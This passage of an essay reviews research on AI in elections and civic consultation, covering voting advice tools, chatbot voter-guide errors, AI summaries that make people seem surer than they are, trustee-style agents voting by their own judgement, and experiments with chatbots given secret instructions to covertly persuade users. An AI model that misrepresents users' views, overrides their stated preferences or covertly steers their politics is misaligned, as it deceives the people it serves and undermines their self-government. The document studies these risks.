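Voting advice applications help voters choose a party in roughly the way multicriteria decision analysis helps patients choose a treatment. The user agrees or disagrees with about thirty statements, on topics such as smoking in bars or adoption by gay couples, and the software finds the party whose answers are closest to hers. The first was a Dutch paper questionnaire from 1989, and such tools have since spread across Europe.

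A designer can change the advice just by changing which statements a tool uses. Say a voter agrees with party A on statements 1, 2 and 3 and with party B on statements 3, 4 and 5. A tool that uses statements 1 to 4 matches her with A by three to two, while one that uses statements 2 to 5 matches her with B by the same score.

Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009), in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, measured how the choice of statements affected voting recommendations in Belgium. Political scientists had drawn up 50 statements for a real application, taking care to balance them, and a random sample of 1,000 Belgians had answered them all. The researchers picked 36 of the statements at random, worked out the best match for each person, and repeated this 500,000 times. Depending on the selection, the same people's answers gave the Flemish Christian democrats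 and their allies anything from 5 to 32 per cent of the recommendations.

Results that extreme were rare. The average was 16 per cent with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so about two-thirds of the selections gave the party between 12 and 20 per cent. That is still a wide range when hundreds of thousands of people use the same selection. Real tools also give differing results. In 2006, only 43 per cent of the Dutch respondents who had used two leading applications got identical advice from both, according to research that Walgrave and colleagues cite.

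A chatbot can at least help people understand the statements. Kamoen and Liebrecht had 229 people fill in a 20-statement questionnaire, some of them with a scripted chatbot that explained difficult terms and the current law. Chatbot users answered an average of 1.63 of six factual questions correctly, compared with 1.20 for the rest. Their sense of being well informed rose more than their actual knowledge did, by 0.60 standard deviations compared with 0.37. The groups were oddly uneven, with 141 people finishing with the chatbot and 88 without it, so they may have differed from the start. In a second experiment, people looked up more information when they could press buttons than when they had to type questions, perhaps because typing a question requires knowing what to ask.

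*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) replaced the questionnaire with a chatbot. Before the 2024 European election, 331 Germans could ask GPT-4o anything about the election and choose which parties and topics to cover. The model then put ten statements to them, compared each answer with the parties' platforms, and finally ranked the parties. Only 39 per cent got through all ten statements. Participants liked the simple language, and some felt that the chatbot had made them reflect, but the study had no comparison group and most participants had already used Germany's main voting advice application. If a model writes the statements during the conversation, Walgrave's problem becomes harder to detect, because each user gets a different, unpublished selection.

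A general-purpose chatbot may not use a fixed matching rule at all. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the survey answers of 6,022 Germans who had voted in 2025. The answers covered taxes and services, immigration, and climate change, along with how important each issue was to the person. Gemini had to recommend a party to each of them. The researchers compared its choices with a simple formula that scores each party *j* as

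−Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|,

where xᵢ is the voter's position on issue *i*, zᵢⱼ is the party's position according to experts, and wᵢ is the issue's importance to her. A party two points away from her on an issue she rates 5, six points away on an issue she rates 1, and in full agreement with her on the third scores −(5 × 2 + 1 × 6) = −16. The party with the score closest to zero is the best match.

Gemini and the formula recommended the same party for just under 70 per cent of the voters. For about half, Gemini's recommendation was closer to their views than the party they had voted for, and for about 12 per cent it was further away. The average gain in closeness was largest among people with little education or little interest in politics, who rarely use voting advice applications. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent of the sample, compared with about 20 per cent under the formula,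 and the far-left Die Linke to 2 per cent, compared with 5. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with other parties on the right.

The formula isn't neutral either, since someone chose the three issues. But a critic can add a fourth and see how the result changes, whereas Atkinson and Saproza could only guess why Gemini favoured the AfD.

### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

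Before the congressional elections of November 2026, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information, according to a survey cited in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026). The two journalists tested six chatbots for *The Washington Post* by requesting voter guides for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist, and Claude presented local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. In 48 per cent of cases the chatbots left out the address's congressional district. Many errors came from websites whose text seemed to be partly written by AI.

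Chatbots also made mistakes about how to vote. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six chatbots in June on ten states' election rules. In English, 29 per cent of the answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong, including 12 per cent that were outdated or wrong. Two gave the wrong date for the election. GPT-5.5 was accurate and complete 89 per cent of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark 61 per cent. Across all six chatbots, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 per cent in English to 55 per cent in Spanish. The researchers had picked states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the national error rate may be lower. When users brought up false claims about election fraud and similar matters, the chatbots usually rejected them.

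None of this contradicts the British experiment, because the questions were about local details that change from one election to the next. Some errors are also disappearing. CyberScoop reported that the error rate of two models had fallen to zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. Yet ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9 per cent of the time. Even if everything in such a list were accurate, a voter relying on it could miss the candidate she would have preferred.

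How people asked seems to have determined whether chatbots would name a favourite candidate. The software company Evertune found that none of the six AI products it tested would answer "who should I vote for" with a name. But Atkinson and Saproza report that the models they tried usually gave a recommendation when pressed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that one voter, who used to work out his choices from the local paper, said he felt "a bit lazy" after consulting a chatbot and wasn't sure everything it told him was correct.

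### Recommending a candidate

A voter can look up an election date on an official website, but not which candidate she should vote for. To recommend a candidate, a system has to decide which issues count, how much each one matters, and how to treat qualities such as honesty that no policy questionnaire measures. Swapping two weights changed which way of closing the budget gap was best for Joan, and a recommendation depends on weights in the same way. A voter who receives only facts still has to do this weighing herself, whereas a system that gives her only a name has done it for her, and she may not realise there was anything to weigh.

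A newspaper prints one endorsement for all its readers, who can argue with it, while a chatbot may privately recommend a different candidate to each user. Brazil's electoral court treated such recommendations as a separate problem from false information. In March 2026 it banned chatbots from giving voting tips, according to Black Belt News Network. However, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) describes a study in which four major chatbots recommended candidates anyway.

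The people with the most to gain from Gemini's advice were those who knew and cared least about politics, so they would lose the most under a ban. Information alone may provide some of the same benefit. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a study in which people who got election information from AI chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences than people who used their preferred sources.

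A system could also make its advice conditional. For example, it could tell a voter that one candidate's record is closer to her view if flooding matters more to her than her tax bill, and that another's is closer if taxes matter more. She would learn nearly as much as if the system had named a candidate, but she would weigh the issues herself. She could also object to the comparison, since she may care about neither issue and be voting on schools.

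## Stating the citizen's view back to them

A county that consults its residents can't read twenty minutes of conversation from each of them, so once a voter has weighed the issues, most designs end with the system summarising her view and asking her to agree. This step also protects her, since language models sometimes get people's views wrong and she is the best judge of when they have. Without it, designers could hardly claim that she endorses the summary, or that the system meets Revel and Pénigaud's mirror criterion that citizens should recognise themselves in a picture of public opinion.

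But the system chooses the words she agrees to. Suppose the system asks Colin what he now thinks about the storm drain measure, and he says, "I'd probably vote yes, I suppose, because of the flooding. But $90 is a lot for some people on my street, and I don't know if the county would spend it well." The system replies that he supports the measure because protecting homes from floods matters more to him than a modest tax increase, and asks whether that is right.

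The summary leaves out Colin's "probably" and his doubt about the county. It calls the sum modest, though he said it was a lot for some of his neighbours, and it ranks flooding above tax, which he never did. Colin may well agree to it anyway, because he did lean that way and its wording is tidier than his. The county will then count him as a firm supporter. A faithful summary would hardly be longer. It could say that he leans towards yes because of the flooding, but worries about the cost to some neighbours and doubts that the county would spend the money well.

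### Firmer than the original

Language models seem to routinely make people sound surer of themselves. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to each give their views on three political proposals as a rating, as bullet points and as a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph from either the rating, the bullet points or the person's paragraph, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing how they had been written.

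On 100-point scales, the AI versions made people seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Apparent confidence rose most for people who had sounded hesitant. It rose 18.3 points for someone whose own paragraph sounded less confident than nine-tenths of the others, but only 2.6 points for someone whose paragraph sounded more confident than nine-tenths. A model is most likely to make people like Colin sound surer of their views.

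The writers left 77 per cent of the AI paragraphs unchanged. In 63 per cent of cases they preferred the AI paragraph to their own for explaining their opinion, and about half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better. Some may have been right, since a person who struggles to write can sound less sure than she is. But the writers had just approved text that made their politics look more extreme, and most said they would not want an AI to do that.

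### Defending answers they never gave

Psychologists in Sweden had already tested how closely people check a record of their own views. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two of each participant's answers to a survey on moral questions, and 69 per cent of participants missed at least one reversal. They call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

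The researchers then tried the trick on voters during the final stretch of Sweden's 2010 election campaign (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). They asked 160 people how they intended to vote and how far they agreed with twelve policies that divided the left from the right, such as a higher petrol tax. The experimenter watched 113 of them fill in the form, secretly prepared answers favouring the other side, and stuck these over the originals. This changed an average of 6.8 answers per person.

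The experimenter asked each person to explain roughly four of the altered answers. People corrected only 22 per cent of these, and 47 per cent of participants corrected none. Those who corrected answers said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected a trick. When people did not correct an answer, they defended a position they had not taken. Someone who had wanted a higher petrol tax might explain why it should be lower, and people often made such arguments knowledgeably and coherently.

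The experimenter then added up the answers to summarise which side the person favoured. The false total contradicted the original leanings of 92 per cent of participants, and all of them accepted it as their own. Their voting intentions then moved 15.9 points towards it on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points among the 47 people whose answers were genuine. Hall and colleagues concluded that 48 per cent were willing to consider switching sides, but that figure includes 12 per cent who were undecided both before and after. Ten per cent switched sides, and 19 per cent went from a firm intention to being undecided.

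The experimenters revealed the trick straight away, so they couldn't tell whether the effect would have lasted. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two experiments, with 140 and 232 people. A tablet moved two of each person's answers across the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 100. People could change the answers with a button on the screen, but they accepted about half of the alterations. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. The table gives the share of these later answers that fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the person's original answer.

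| Type of answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted, first experiment | 73% | 41% |
| Altered and accepted, second experiment | 67% | 47% |
| Not altered, first experiment | 11% | 12% |
| Not altered, second experiment | 13% | 17% |

These figures probably overstate the effect. People were more likely to accept alterations to answers they had been less confident about, and those answers might have changed more anyway. A fairer comparison includes the alterations people corrected, because the altered answers were selected at random. On that basis, an alteration still moved attitudes by 12 or 13 points within minutes and by roughly 5 to 7 points a week later.

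Half the participants only had to read out the altered answers, while the others also had to give reasons for them. With the two experiments pooled, people who accepted an alteration and only read it out moved about 20 points towards it within minutes, and people who also gave reasons moved about 30. A week later the shifts were about 10 and 20 points. How long people spent giving reasons made no clear difference. People who did well on a short test of analytical reasoning were better at catching the alterations, but people involved in politics were not.

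The effect on votes may not carry over to other countries. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants were also less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration.

A summary can also affect how people see themselves. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) reports that false feedback made Americans consider themselves more open to competing candidates, at least briefly. The feedback was flattering, and the researchers thought calling people "wishy-washy" might have had a different effect. Colin may therefore be more comfortable with his doubts if a system describes him as open-minded than if it describes him as indecisive.

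An honest AI system would rarely reverse someone's view, so we can't use these experiments to estimate how often summaries mislead. They do show that a citizen's agreement with a summary is weak evidence of its accuracy, since many of the Swedish voters accepted a description of their political opponents' views as their own.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A system can also supply words while a person is still working out what to say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had set up to argue that social media is either good or bad for society.

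People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had no assistant. Few noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of people who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, and only 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it did.

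The effect has held up with better models and more divisive topics. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports on a follow-up from March 2026, in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Those who saw biased suggestions, including people who accepted none of them, ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

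In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by replaying writing sessions to 19 participants and asking what they had been thinking. Whenever participants paused for a second or two, a suggestion appeared, and they stopped looking for their own ideas and started judging the AI's. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Participants still felt in control because they could delete what they had accepted. The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that topics from the suggestions tended to appear in people's essays, even when people had typed the words themselves.

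These assistants were told to argue one side, so a non-directive system should have less influence. But a summary puts the voter in much the same position, because she has to judge a ready-made sentence. It is easier to agree that a sentence isn't wrong than that it says what she thinks, and Colin's summary would probably meet only the easier standard.

### Agents that deliberate for absent people

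Colin at least sees his summary before the county does, but some systems store a person's views and submit opinions for her when she isn't there. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent. The agent interviews her and saves what it learns in a memory she can edit. It then joins online deliberations on a schedule, without asking her each time. In each one, it writes an opinion on her behalf and ranks proposed group statements. The site combines the agents' rankings to choose a winning statement.

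The interview already gives the agent a good deal of influence. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys give the example of a parent discussing a social media ban for under-15s. She leans towards the ban when asked how worried she is about children's mental health online, but against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. When her answers are vague, the agent also has to decide what she meant.

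To check for unfaithful representation, Low and colleagues measured how similar the agents' opinions were. If an agent lacks information about its user and falls back on what the underlying model would say anyway, opinions written for different users should be similar. On a measure where 1 means identical in meaning, opinions written from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories did not make the opinions more distinctive.

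This is suggestive, but only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to do one may have more distinctive views. Variety is also only a rough stand-in for fidelity, as the researchers acknowledge, because an agent could give each user a different wrong opinion.

Users could have caught the errors, and the site emailed them weekly about an action that looked likely to misrepresent them. Yet only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but Low and Duys suspect that people don't bother to check when the outcome won't change anything. A correction also changes only the agent's memory, and therefore only its future opinions. If the agent has already misrepresented a user in ten similar deliberations, she has to find and fix each of those opinions.

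### Delegates and trustees

An agent that speaks for someone needs a rule for what to do when her stated views don't cover a question, or when they seem bad for her. Political theorists distinguish between a delegate, who votes as constituents would, and a trustee, who uses his own judgement about what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, telling voters in Bristol that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment".

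Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two in AI models, using 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted how each person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes and a no would be for that person at different times, and chose the better one overall. In one version, the score for each option was

(1 − w) × short-term benefit + w × long-term benefit,

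where w is the weight on the long term. Suppose a model rates a yes on the storm drains at 40 for Colin in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no at 60 and 50. Yes then scores 40 + 30w and no scores 60 − 10w, so yes wins if w is above 0.5. A designer who sets w at 0.4 casts Colin's vote against the drains, and one who sets it at 0.6 casts it in favour.

On questions where experts largely agree, emphasising the long term generally moved the votes towards the experts' view. For example, support for allowing genetically modified food rose from 53 per cent when GPT-4o mini acted as a delegate to 100 per cent when it acted as a trustee. In one of the exceptions, support for higher tariffs rose from 63 to 99 per cent with Claude Sonnet as a trustee, although most economists favour free trade.

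On contested questions, the trustees tended to move towards the position the model took when it had no voter to represent. GPT-4o's support for more immigration went from 66 to 98 per cent. The models also differed in their judgements of what was good for the same people. As a trustee, Claude Haiku voted for counting race and gender in hiring and admissions on behalf of 26 per cent of the voters, and GPT-4o did so for 89 per cent, though the two had been only six points apart as delegates.

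The voters were simulated and the models are now old, so the exact numbers matter little. But any trustee needs some idea of what is good for a person, and someone other than the voter decides what that is. The standard of what she would want if fully informed has the same problem. A delegate is safer for a civic system, but it can only follow preferences that exist. It would have to guess how to vote on Colin's behalf, so it also needs to be allowed to abstain.

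### Checking the summary before it counts

The simplest safeguard is a general warning, but it doesn't seem to work. Röttger and colleagues told some writers that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, but the warning had no reliable effect on how often the writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. A disclaimer also failed in the follow-up that Science News reported. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did little better.

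Röttger and colleagues did reduce the exaggeration with a more elaborate method. They had the model write several versions and used other models, trained on readers' ratings, to pick the one closest to the writer's own stance. The exaggeration fell from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the AI's text to their own in only 49 per cent of cases, down from 59. A county should accept that trade-off, even if a company selling a writing tool might not, because choosing summaries by how readily residents approved them would tend to favour the exaggerated ones.

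Quoting the person's own words is a more direct remedy. If Colin's summary had to include "probably" and "I don't know if the county would spend it well", the system could not have presented him as a firm supporter so easily. Low and Duys suggest something similar for group statements, in which quotations would support every claim about what participants believe, but they have not tested it. The writing experiments offer some indirect support, because the AI's text misrepresented people less when the model started from their full paragraph than when it had only a rating or bullet points. But it still misrepresented them, so the quotation should appear word for word. The system also has to choose what to quote, and quoting only "I'd probably vote yes" would mislead the county.

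A system could instead offer two summaries, one describing Colin as leaning towards yes and the other as undecided. He would then have to compare their content rather than just approve a sentence. The two would need to be equally well written, since writers who chose between their own paragraph and the AI's usually took the AI's. Colin should also be able to reject both, or the system will have reduced his view to two options of its own.

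The system could mark what it inferred. It would show the claim that flooding matters more to Colin than tax separately, and tell him that he never said it. Unlike the warnings that failed, this points to a particular sentence he can check. People might not check it, though, since few of the website's users revised anything after emails about specific actions. This approach also relies on the model to identify correctly which parts it inferred. It would be safer to leave out any inference the person hasn't confirmed.

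Most designs already invite corrections before asking for agreement, but an invitation alone is weak. Participants in Strandberg and colleagues' study accepted half of the false answers even though they had a button for changing them. The system could ask a more specific question, such as "What have I left out?" It could also ask people to write down their view before they see the summary, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the co-writing experiments, does before he uses AI for writing. Röttger and colleagues' participants wrote their views first and still preferred the AI's version, but doing so does give people a record to compare the summary with.

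The system should probably not ask "Why do you think that?" until the person has checked the summary, because giving reasons for a false answer made people move further towards it. But asking for reasons may also help people notice errors. Those who had to give reasons corrected about 54 per cent of the altered answers, compared with about 45 per cent for those who only read them out, though that difference could be chance. Asking how sure the person is of the summary might be a better way to catch errors. If they are less sure of it than they were of their own earlier answer, as the participants in Argentina were, the system should go back to what they said.

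The last safeguard is to ask again later, without showing the summary. Suppose 100 residents accept their summaries, but 20 of the summaries put them on the wrong side. If these errors behave like the alterations in Sweden, about 11 of the 20 people will have returned to their original side a week later. About 12 of the other 80 will have changed sides through ordinary drift. The county would find 23 people whose answers contradict their summaries, about half of them because of an error, and would miss the other 9 errors. It could show those 23 people what they originally said and ask which answer they want to keep. It would have to compare the summaries with the original conversations to find the 9 it missed.

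## How far AI conversations move political views

Even a perfectly accurate summary of a resident's view only shows the county what she thought when the conversation ended. If the conversation changed her view, the summary partly reflects the software's influence. How much this matters depends on how far such conversations move people, and researchers have measured effects that differ about tenfold. The effects are largest when a model tries to persuade someone who has come to discuss politics, and smallest when it works its arguments into conversations about other things. A model with no position to defend seems to fall in between, which is a problem for civic systems because most of them aim to have no position.

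### Models that try to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a political statement, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

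The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what makes an AI more persuasive.

| Change | Extra shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (Llama models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
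| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the gap between them most likely comes from post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. To pick among draft replies, a second model predicted how much each would change the person's mind. With its help, a small Llama model that anyone can download moved people about 9 points instead of 6, as much as the earlier GPT-4o did. A campaign could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the biggest model or a leading company's cooperation.

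Telling the model about the user made little difference, despite widespread worry about arguments tailored to each voter. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one, or for interactive messages. Hackenburg's team, by contrast, found that a conversation moved people 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word text by the same model. The difference was only about three points, which a very large experiment is more likely to detect.

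Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies, including some that political scientists had developed for human campaigners. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

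Overall, the researchers' automated fact-checking rated 81 per cent of those claims as accurate. But when the later GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and the share rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive conditions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start, and that about 30 per cent of the claims would be inaccurate.

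The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one Llama model to make facts up, it persuaded people no better than when told to use real ones. That is a weak test, because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But the number of false claims also made no clear difference across all the conditions once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. So models probably persuade people by making many claims, and become less accurate as they make more.

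This is a problem for civic systems, which need facts as much as persuasive systems do. Hamid's one-sided conversation would have passed a check for false claims. We can't conclude from one-sided conversations that each extra fact in favour of the drains would add 0.3 points to their support in a briefing that covers both sides. But a system that gives eight facts about flooding and two about cost probably still moves people towards the drains in the same way, whether or not anyone meant it to.

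An experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues suggests that clarification explains at most part of this movement. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly matched them with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, with instructions to be respectful and fact-based. Polskie Radio reports that the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Those shifts are about four times as large as those earlier experiments found for video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The researchers saw similar effects in Canada and Poland.

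The facts can't have favoured both candidates, so at least some of these voters moved because of the side the researchers assigned to the model. The participants moved even though they knew, as Nature Asia points out, that the AI would try to persuade them.

Views of presidential candidates shifted less than views on policy issues, perhaps because people have firmer opinions about candidates. Most residents have never thought about storm drains, so their opinions on the subject may be easier to shift than those measured in either study.

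### Arguments hidden in everyday chats

The participants in these experiments had signed up for a political conversation. Most people use chatbots to plan trips or write emails, and a company that wanted to influence them would have to work its arguments into those conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot to test how well this would work in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

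The researchers recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for the next eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only if the subject fitted naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

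Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Imagine 100 people lined up by how much they support a basic income, with one woman in the middle. If their answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations towards support would move her past about 14 of the others, and a shift of 0.034 would move her past about one.

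The open conversation shifted views by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and the stealth campaign shifted them by 0.05. Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions, about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot measure. The open conversation would have moved the vote by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. The stealth campaign would have moved it by one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

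The main obstacle was that basic income hardly ever came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news and suggested economic topics on its home page. Even then, 40 per cent of the group never encountered an argument about basic income, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations.

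The rarity of persuasive conversations doesn't fully explain the small effect. Among people who heard the chatbot's side because of its secret instructions, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The researchers also used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them. The top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further. Passing remarks may be too brief to change people's minds. The stealth chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income when it raised the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

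A more determined company might shift views more by training the model to persuade, instead of just adding an instruction, or by slanting its answers on many subjects at once. A shift of one point, if real, could also decide a close election. Still, the experiment is somewhat reassuring about ordinary chatbots, especially because the researchers picked a subject on which they expected people's views to be easy to change.

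### When people come to talk politics

That reassurance mostly doesn't carry over to a civic dialogue, where the citizen has come to discuss politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its Claude models in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. In a tool for ballot measures, nearly every conversation does, and the voter expects the system to discuss the measure from the start and at length.

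In other respects, a civic dialogue is quite unlike the experiment's open conversation, in which the chatbot argued one side throughout. A smaller trial that Velez and colleagues ran before the main experiment may be a better guide. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It gave some people a balanced account of the pros and cons, while for others it was instructed, much as in the stealth version, to present social media more favourably. The slanted version moved people's views by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101.

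So among people who had agreed to discuss the subject, a slant that no one had pointed out had about five times the effect of the stealth campaign. A county would face much the same situation if it gave voters a system without knowing that the underlying model leaned one way.

The people who most need such a system may also be the easiest to move. The open conversation about basic income seemed to have somewhat more effect on people who began near the middle of the scale, although this depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

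### A model with no position

A county would not knowingly instruct its system to favour one side, so the effect of a model that has been given no position is more relevant. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to rate their view of feminism on a scale from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Three groups then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes and answered the question again. A fourth group recorded a short statement of their views without any AI.

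The model's instructions for one of the three groups were non-directive. They gave it the topic and told it to keep its answers short and the conversation going. The instructions for the other two groups added that the model supported one side and should maintain its stance "if tenable". None of the instructions told it to persuade anyone. The table shows how far each group moved compared with the people who spoke alone.

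| Model's position | Shift on the 11-point scale | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | 0.36 |
| None | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | 0.14 |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" | 0.14 |

The last column divides each shift by 2.68 points, the standard deviation of people's opening answers. Comparisons between studies are only rough because the countries and subjects differ. But ten minutes with a model that defended no position moved people about as far as ten minutes with one that argued feminism had gone too far, and about four times as far as the eight weeks of stealth.

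The figure of 0.37 is for someone who began at the midpoint, so it describes a move away from the middle, apparently unlike the move towards it that Enríquez found after Socratic dialogue. The researchers estimated that the shift was larger the more strongly people thought that feminism had gone too far. Someone who started at 8 would have moved about 0.7 points towards "not far enough", while someone who started at 2 would hardly have moved. This pattern was less clear in an alternative analysis, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

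Averages also hide a good deal of individual movement. The standard deviation of people's changes was 1.49 points after the non-directive conversation and 0.92 for those who spoke alone. Many people must therefore have moved by a point or more, and not all in the same direction.

The non-directive instructions in the feminism experiment gave the model no position to argue, but they did not ask it to be neutral, to cover both sides or to keep its own facts out of the discussion. In 73 per cent of the non-directive conversations it brought up evidence or examples that the user hadn't mentioned, and in nearly all of them it recast the user's points in different terms. The experiment therefore shows that leaving out a position isn't enough to make a model neutral, but we can't infer from it how far a system with detailed rules, such as Li, Qian and colleagues' AI reflector, would move voters.

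It also suggests that one model may not argue both sides of a question equally well. When GPT-4o defended the view that feminism had not gone far enough, it addressed the opening reasons of 83 per cent of the users who disagreed. When it defended the opposite view, it did so for only 25 per cent of those who disagreed, and more often hedged or changed the subject. If a county asks a single model to argue for and against the drains, it could get a confident case for one side and an evasive case for the other.

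Frantzi and colleagues suspect that training gave the model a leaning of its own. They acknowledge that widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far may also be scarcer, or that people may have given a more socially acceptable answer after discussing the subject. The experiment covered one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and it measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. Newer models may lean differently or less. Nearly half of the people who talked to the model said they had learned something new, and some of them may have changed their minds for that reason rather than because the model steered them.

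### Asking a model for information

In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots sway voters who just want information and aren't inviting the model to discuss their opinions. Each of the 1,500 American participants answered four questions about policies. Before answering some of these, chosen at random, they had to spend at least three minutes with a chatbot. About two-thirds of their messages were requests for information, and only about 15 per cent were attempts to debate.

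The researchers had separately asked the models the same policy questions, but did not show participants the models' answers. People who used a chatbot were still 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the model, and 8 points more likely on policing. The effect was no smaller among those who followed politics closely or were familiar with chatbots.

The experiment probably overstates the effect a voter should expect, for two reasons. Aldahoul and colleagues chose models for their strong views on each topic. They also compared the chatbot users with people who had no chatbot and typically answered within 16 seconds, so some of the effect may come from spending several minutes on the question and reading about it. Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots with web search in Britain and found that both moved opinions in much the same way.

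A model's overall politics may not predict how it will influence people on a particular measure. Mistral Nemo, for example, gave strongly liberal answers on health care and immigration but strongly conservative ones on gun control and the police. Averaging such answers can make a model look moderate. To find out whether a model would favour the drains, a county would have to test it on that specific issue.

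### Agreeing too soon

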